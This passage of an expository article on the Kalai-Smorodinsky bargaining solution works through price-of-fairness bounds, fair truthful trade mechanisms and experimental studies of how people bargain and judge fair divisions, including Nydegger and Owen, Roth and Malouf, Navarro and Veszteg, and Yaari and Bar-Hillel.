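One of the rules they study, "max-min fairness", divides each person's utility by that person's maximum before applying leximin, although its name can suggest that it compares raw utilities. With two people the rule is therefore the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and with more it is Imai's leximin version. If everyone's maximum is the same, the price of fairness is also the loss compared with the relative utilitarian solution.

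For two people with a maximum of 1 each, suppose Kalai-Smorodinsky gives (t, t), where t is at least ½. No feasible point can lie above the line from (0, 1) through (t, t) to the right of (t, t), because mixing such a point with (0, 1) would give both people more than t. That line reaches x₁ = 1 at a height of 2 − 1/t. The same argument works with the players exchanged, so the total is at most 3 − 1/t. The Kalai-Smorodinsky total is 2t, and the ratio

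2t / (3 − 1/t)

is smallest at t = ⅔, where it is 8/9. The loss is therefore at most 1/9, or 11.1 per cent. It reaches this size in the same set that separates Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky the most, where the totals are 1.5 and 1.33.

For n people, the bound is 1 − 4n/(n + 1)². Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, give the exact worst case for the Nash solution, which is lower:

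| People | Equal fractions, with leximin | Nash |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 25% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 36% | 25% |
| 5 | 44% | 30% |
| 10 | 67% | 47% |

In a simple communication network, the loss reaches the bound of 44 per cent for five people. Three links in a row each have a capacity of 1. Three short connections use one link each, and two long connections use all three. Equal fractions give every connection a third of a link's capacity, for a total of 5/3. Shutting out the long connections would raise the total to 3, because each unit for a long connection takes a unit from each of the three short ones.

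These percentages assume that everyone's maximum is equal. Cao and colleagues point out that this is harmless if utilities only represent preferences, since we can then rescale them, but not if they measure money, years of life or flight delays. For two people whose largest gains are in the ratio r to 1, with r at least 1, the exact bound is

1 − 4(r + 1)/(r + 2)² if r is at most 2, and ½ − 1/(2r) if r is larger.

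For Alice and George, r is 70/30 and the bound is 29 per cent. Bertsimas and colleagues' earlier formula gives 37 per cent. The actual loss in dollars is 23 per cent, because the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution produces a total gain of 53.8 dollars and plan R produces 70. The Nash solution loses 25 per cent. However, plan R gives Alice no more than she would get without a deal, so she has no reason to sign.

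Bertsimas and colleagues make a similar point about air traffic. Researchers had proposed schedules that would greatly reduce the total cost of delays in the United States, but most remained unused, apparently because some airlines would have lost out. The higher total from an efficient agreement can't be achieved if people refuse the agreement because they consider it unfair.

The bounds also depend on convexity. Suppose one person can have everything, worth 1, or the two can split it, which ruins it and leaves each with 0.01. Without lotteries, equalising fractions loses 98 per cent of the total. Limits on the size of items can prevent such losses. *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (2015) studies two people who fill a shared capacity with their own indivisible items, and finds that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution loses at most half if no item takes up more than two thirds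 of the capacity.

### When traders keep their values private

So far the arbitrator has known everyone's utility. *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Feng and Manaker Morag, 2025) studies a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an item. It considers trading rules under which neither trader gains by lying or loses by taking part. Each trader's ideal is the highest expected gain that trader could get under any such rule, and a rule is fair if it gives both traders the same fraction of their ideals.

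Suppose the item is worth nothing to the seller, and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The buyer's ideal price is 0, for an expected gain of 0.5, and the seller's is 0.5, for an expected gain of 0.25. At a price p, the seller expects p(1 − p) and the buyer (1 − p)²/2. The fractions are equal when

4p(1 − p) = (1 − p)²,

which gives p = 0.2. Each trader gets 64 per cent of their ideal, and the total is 0.48, or 96 per cent of the largest possible total. Equal gains would require a price of ⅓ and keep only 89 per cent. For some other distributions of the buyer's value, equal gains lose almost everything, because the seller can never earn much and the rule holds the buyer down to the same amount.

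The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution keeps at least half of the largest total that a truthful rule could achieve. This is because a coin flip between the two traders' favourite rules gives each of them half of their ideal on average, and the largest total cannot exceed the sum of the ideals. Babaioff and colleagues show that no better guarantee is possible in general, but they find higher ones under common assumptions. If the seller's value is zero and the buyer's distribution is "regular", a standard technical condition, a fair fixed price keeps at least 85.1 per cent of the largest total.

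Under a stricter condition, a monotone hazard rate, the guarantee is 91.3 per cent. Roughly, this condition means that as the price rises, each further small increase drives away at least as large a fraction of the remaining buyers as the one before. If the seller's value is also uncertain and both distributions meet this condition, the guarantee is 58.1 per cent.

Babaioff, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms*, extend the analysis to one item and n buyers whose values come independently from the same distribution. The paper treats the buyers as a single party, so the seller's revenue and the buyers' total surplus must each be the same fraction of their maximum. The solution again keeps at least half of the largest possible welfare. This guarantee improves to n/(n + 1), or 91 per cent with ten buyers, if the distribution is regular and its hazard rate never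 rises, which happens when a few buyers may have very high values.

With a rising hazard rate, which helped when there was one buyer, the share of welfare the solution keeps can still fall close to half in very large markets. In the worst-case example, many of the n buyers share the highest possible value, K = ½√(ln n). An auction would drive the price up to K and leave the buyers with almost nothing. The buyers would do best if the seller gave the item away at random, but then it would usually go to someone who values it much less. The solution has to compromise between the two. However, K grows so slowly that it is only about 1.86 with a million buyers, and the solution then still keeps at least 73 per cent of the welfare.

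More supply also helps. If values have a rising hazard rate and each buyer wants one unit, Babaioff and colleagues guarantee 65 per cent with one unit for every ten buyers and 79 per cent with one for every two, but 73 per cent with one for each buyer.

In the worst-case example with a single item, the Nash solution keeps almost none of the welfare as the market grows, and Babaioff and colleagues conclude that Kalai-Smorodinsky is more robust. But their Nash solution multiplies the seller's gain by the gain of every individual buyer, so each buyer counts as a separate party. When they multiply the seller's revenue by the buyers' total surplus, the Nash solution also keeps at least half of the welfare. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would do just as badly if it treated the n buyers as separate parties. Each buyer's ideal would be to get the item for free, and n buyers cannot all get more than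 1/n of that, so the seller could not get more than 1/n of her ideal either.

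## Do people agree on the outcomes the solution selects?

Researchers have tested the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as a prediction by watching people bargain for themselves, and as advice by asking people with nothing at stake which division is fair.

### Thirty pairs and a dollar

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, tested whether agreements depend on the scale of a player's payoffs and on a player's best possible payoff. They paid 60 male students a dollar each and seated them in pairs at a table. Ten pairs had to divide another dollar. Ten more had the same task, except that player 1 could not receive more than 60 cents. The last ten had to divide 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to player 1 and 1 cent each to player 2. Pairs who failed to agree got nothing more.

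| Task | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal gains | What all ten pairs did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dollar | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| One dollar, player 1 capped at 60 cents | 50, 50 | 37.5, 62.5 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 60 chips | 60, 30 | 60, 30 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |

Capping player 1's payoff at 60 cents lowers their ideal payoff from 100 cents, so under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution player 1 should get less than without the cap. The cap didn't change what people agreed to. When pairs divided 60 chips instead, scale invariance required 30 chips each, but every pair gave 20 to player 1 and 40 to player 2. Both players then received the same amount of money, because each chip was worth twice as much to player 1.

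The capped game supports Nash's independence axiom, but the students also satisfied Kalai and Smorodinsky's monotonicity axiom. Monotonicity requires only that player 1 not lose when the cap is removed, and player 1 got 50 cents either way. Nydegger and Owen nevertheless concluded that the game supports independence over monotonicity. The students did violate scale invariance, which both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions depend on.

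### Bargaining over lottery tickets

Nydegger and Owen treated cents as utilities, which is wrong for anyone who is averse to risk. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, avoided this by having players divide lottery tickets. A player with 40 per cent of the tickets had a 40 per cent chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise got nothing. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, those tickets are worth 0.4 however the player feels about gambling, so changing the size of a prize changes only the unit of utility.

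Nineteen pairs of players bargained anonymously through computer terminals, and each player played four games against different opponents. In 11 pairs both players knew both prizes, while in the other eight each player knew only their own. When both prizes were 1 dollar, players divided the tickets about equally. When player 1's prize was 1.25 dollars and player 2's was 3.75, players who knew both prizes gave player 1 a larger share of the tickets than player 2, by 35 percentage points on average. A gap of 50 points would have made their expected winnings equal. Players who knew only their own prize still divided the tickets about equally.

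Two of the games capped player 2 at 60 per cent of the tickets. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution then gives 62.5 per cent to player 1 and 37.5 per cent to player 2, a gap of 25 points. With equal prizes, player 1 led by an average of 2 points among fully informed players, and player 2 led by an average of 1 point among the others. With unequal prizes and full information, the cap reduced player 1's lead from 35 points to 22, although under the solution it should have helped player 1.

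Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, had 46 pairs divide chips with a cash value. In one game, player 1 had to give up two chips for each chip player 2 gained, so player 1 could have at most 150 and player 2 at most 75. Scale invariance requires 75 for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2, but most pairs who did not know the value of each other's chips agreed on 50 each. They equalised the one quantity both could see. The less informed players in the earlier experiment had done the same with tickets, which offers another explanation for why scale invariance seemed to hold when players did not know each other's prizes.

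Roth and Malouf also report a game in which the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions differ, although they used it to compare two versions of the equal-gains rule. The players divided chances of winning 10 dollars instead of 5. Their chances could add up to at most 90 per cent, and player 2's could not exceed 40. The Nash solution gives them 50 and 40 per cent, and Kalai-Smorodinsky gives them about 62 and 28. Nineteen trials produced 15 agreements, and ten of these were exactly 50 and 40. The agreement closest to Kalai-Smorodinsky was 59 and 31, which occurred once. The results are clear evidence against Kalai-Smorodinsky, but they don't clearly support Nash, because 50 and 40 is also the most equal division that uses the full 90 per cent.

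Most players did not insist on equality when it was wasteful. In another game, player 1 could have up to 60 per cent and player 2 up to 30, regardless of how much the other took. In 17 of 19 trials they took 60 and 30, the outcome that both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions select. Only one pair chose 30 each.

### Hens, eggs and taxes

In the largest test of the axioms, *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (2020), Navarro and Veszteg recruited 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all students. In each round, new pairs had five minutes to divide 150 imaginary hens, using offers and free chat. Each hen laid one or two eggs, which the experimenters bought for 1 euro cent or 1 yen each. Twelve treatments varied the number of eggs per hen, the hens each player would have without an agreement, and a tax of 66 per cent on one player's income above a limit.

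When the players' positions were identical, about 90 per cent of pairs split the hens equally. When player 2's hens laid two eggs instead of one, the most common agreement was 100 hens for player 1 and 50 for player 2, so that each earned 100. Each would have had 30 hens without an agreement, so player 1 got 78 per cent of the largest possible gain and player 2 got 22 per cent. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would have given them 50 per cent each.

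One of the tax treatments resembles Nydegger and Owen's cap. Each player's hens laid one egg apiece, and player 1 paid tax on any income above 75. The tax lowers player 1's ideal payoff, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives player 1 about 66 hens instead of 75. The great majority of pairs still agreed on 75 hens each.

Navarro and Veszteg conclude that their data support Pareto optimality, symmetry, independence of irrelevant alternatives and individual monotonicity, and contradict scale invariance. They found the same pattern when 84 further volunteers divided tokens instead of hens. They also compared the agreements with six solutions, of which these five did best on at least one measure or matter most here:

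| Solution | Exact matches | Average distance from agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 45.5% | 20.6 |
| Deal-me-out | 43.0% | 11.7 |
| Nash | 27.7% | 17.3 |
| Equal gains | 24.4% | 15.2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 12.7% | 17.3 |

"Deal-me-out" selects equal money unless that would leave somebody worse off than without an agreement. That person then gets exactly their disagreement payoff, and the other gets the rest. Kalai-Smorodinsky does badly at matching agreements exactly, partly because it often selects numbers such as 66, while people prefer round ones. It ties with Nash on average distance from the agreements. When Navarro and Veszteg used all six solutions together to explain the agreements statistically, only Kalai-Smorodinsky, equal money and deal-me-out made a significant contribution, so Nash did not.

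Other experiments mostly also find support for equal outcomes. Kalinowski (2009), in *Experimental Comparative Study of Duopoly and Bilateral Monopoly*, considered the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions for firms that negotiate over profits, and the results supported the egalitarian one. But *Effect of reduced opportunities on bargaining outcomes* (2020) describes earlier findings on independence as inconclusive, and reports that removing options affected agreements in an experiment with players of unequal status.

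### Why money is a poor test

Players can easily find and defend an equal split of money in a five-minute chat, whereas equal fractions take some calculation. When players could not compare money, they could still count tickets or chips. A couple dividing a house, a car and a boat have no such common unit. A rule based on fractions would be most useful in cases like this, but these experiments provide little evidence about them.

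The experimenters also assumed the players' utilities instead of measuring them. Lottery tickets solve the problem of risk aversion, but they do not help if people care about what the other player gets. Suppose that in the chip game, each cent of difference in earnings bothers the player who earns more as much as losing 0.7 cents. Player 1 could gain 2 cents by taking another chip from an equal division, but this would open a gap of 3 cents, which feels like a loss of 2.1 cents. Player 2 would lose even more by taking a chip. If each cent of difference bothers the player who earns less at least as much, 40 cents each is the best outcome for both players, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution selects it.

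Navarro and Veszteg's data show that players cared about more than money. In one treatment, the stronger player would have earned 180 without an agreement and the weaker player 30. More than half of the agreements left at least one player with less than they would have earned by not agreeing. Neither the Nash solution nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can explain this if utility is measured in money.

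The solution could still be sound advice even if it consistently failed to predict behaviour. An arbitrator may know that two people would split the money equally if left alone and still believe that one of them deserves more. The judgements of people outside the dispute are more relevant to whether the advice is sound than the behaviour of the bargainers.

### Grapefruit and avocados

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem for the most just way to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith. They added this one question to the end of the entrance examination.

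In the first version, both men want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. If both get nothing when they disagree, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith the rest of the fruit. Each then has 800 milligrams, two thirds of what he could get from all the fruit. The competitive rule gives Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados.

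In other versions, Smith gets less of the vitamin from each fruit, or the numbers describe something other than needs. For tastes, they are the highest prices in cents that the men would pay for a pound of fruit. For beliefs, they are the amounts of vitamin that each man thinks the fruit contains. The table shows the percentage of respondents who chose each division:

| Smith's value per fruit | Respondents | Both fruits split equally | 2 or 4 grapefruit for Jones | 6 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
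|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs, 50 | 163 | 8 | – | 0 | 82 | 8 | 2 |
| Needs, 20 | 146 | 4 | 82 | 4 | 7 | – | 3 |
| Needs, 9.1 | 52 | 17 | 38 | 27 | 6 | – | 12 |
| Tastes, 50 | 122 | 9 | – | 4 | 28 | 24 | 35 |
| Tastes, 20 | 102 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 28 | – | 47 |
| Beliefs, 50 | 145 | 34 | – | 4 | 51 | 4 | 7 |

Except in the equal split, Smith gets all the avocados and the remaining grapefruit. A dash marks a division that was not an option in the question.

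The 82 per cent in the first row could have been choosing the Kalai-Smorodinsky division or equal amounts of vitamin, since the two coincide there. They differ in the second row, where Smith's value falls from 50 to 20. This only changes the unit of his utility, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution still gives Jones 8 grapefruit, but equalising the vitamin gives him only 4. Support for the Kalai-Smorodinsky division fell to 7 per cent, and 82 per cent now chose equal vitamin. When needs are measurable, most people evidently want to compare them. This preference has limits, since most respondents rejected equal vitamin when Smith's value was 9.1 and it left Jones with only 2 grapefruit.

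The results differed when the question was about tastes. Yaari and Bar-Hillel emphasise that support for equal benefit fell from 28 to 6 per cent when Smith's value fell to 20. However, 28 per cent still chose to give Jones 8 grapefruit, which no longer equalised benefits but gave each person the same fraction of their maximum benefit. This is the study's best evidence for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, though more people preferred the competitive division. When Smith's value was 50, another 24 per cent gave Jones 9 grapefruit, which is both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if disagreement means an equal split.

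When the men differed in their beliefs, a third of respondents ignored the difference and split both fruits equally. A separate question was how to divide an estate worth 1,000 dollars between two brothers, one of whom believed it was worth 1,200 dollars and the other 800. Of 62 respondents, 52 per cent gave the brothers 500 dollars each. The other 48 per cent gave 600 dollars to the first and 400 to the second, so that each would think he had received half.

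Yaari and Bar-Hillel also tested whether utilities contain enough information to decide what is just. In a new question, grapefruit contain only vitamin F and avocados only vitamin G. Smith needs only G, while Jones needs F, plus half a milligram of G to absorb each milligram of F. The feasible utilities are the same as in the first row of the table, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution again gives each man 800. This was chosen by 37 per cent of 110 respondents, compared with 82 per cent before. The share who preferred 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith rose from 2 per cent to 38 per cent. Here that outcome splits the avocados equally and gives Jones the grapefruit, which Smith cannot use. This is a sensible way to divide the fruit, but a rule based only on utilities must select the same utilities in both questions.

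The questionnaire may have favoured equal benefit, because it listed the amount of vitamin each man would get under each division but not the fractions. Respondents also had only five minutes, although economists who had several weeks to consider the question about beliefs gave similar answers. Yaari and Bar-Hillel hold that a theory of justice must be tested against judgements like these, but they accept that a good enough theory could eventually justify rejecting some of them.

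### What users think of Adjusted Winner

Herreiner and Puppe (2007) used a questionnaire to compare several ideas of fairness, including freedom from envy and equality between people. Respondents saw how much each of two people valued each item and cared mainly about equality, then efficiency. This gives some support to rules that compare how well people do, such as the egalitarian division rule, but it does not show that people would first divide each person's values by that person's total.

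Adjusted Winner does this when it gives two people the same number of points out of 100. In one laboratory experiment, 39 pairs of people learned seven procedures, including Adjusted Winner, used them to divide six gift certificates from different shops, and rated the results for fairness and satisfaction. The simplest procedures, such as taking turns to choose, scored better than Adjusted Winner and the other sophisticated ones, apparently because people wanted each person to receive the same number of certificates. But each certificate was worth 10 dollars, so receiving three each also meant receiving the same amount of money.
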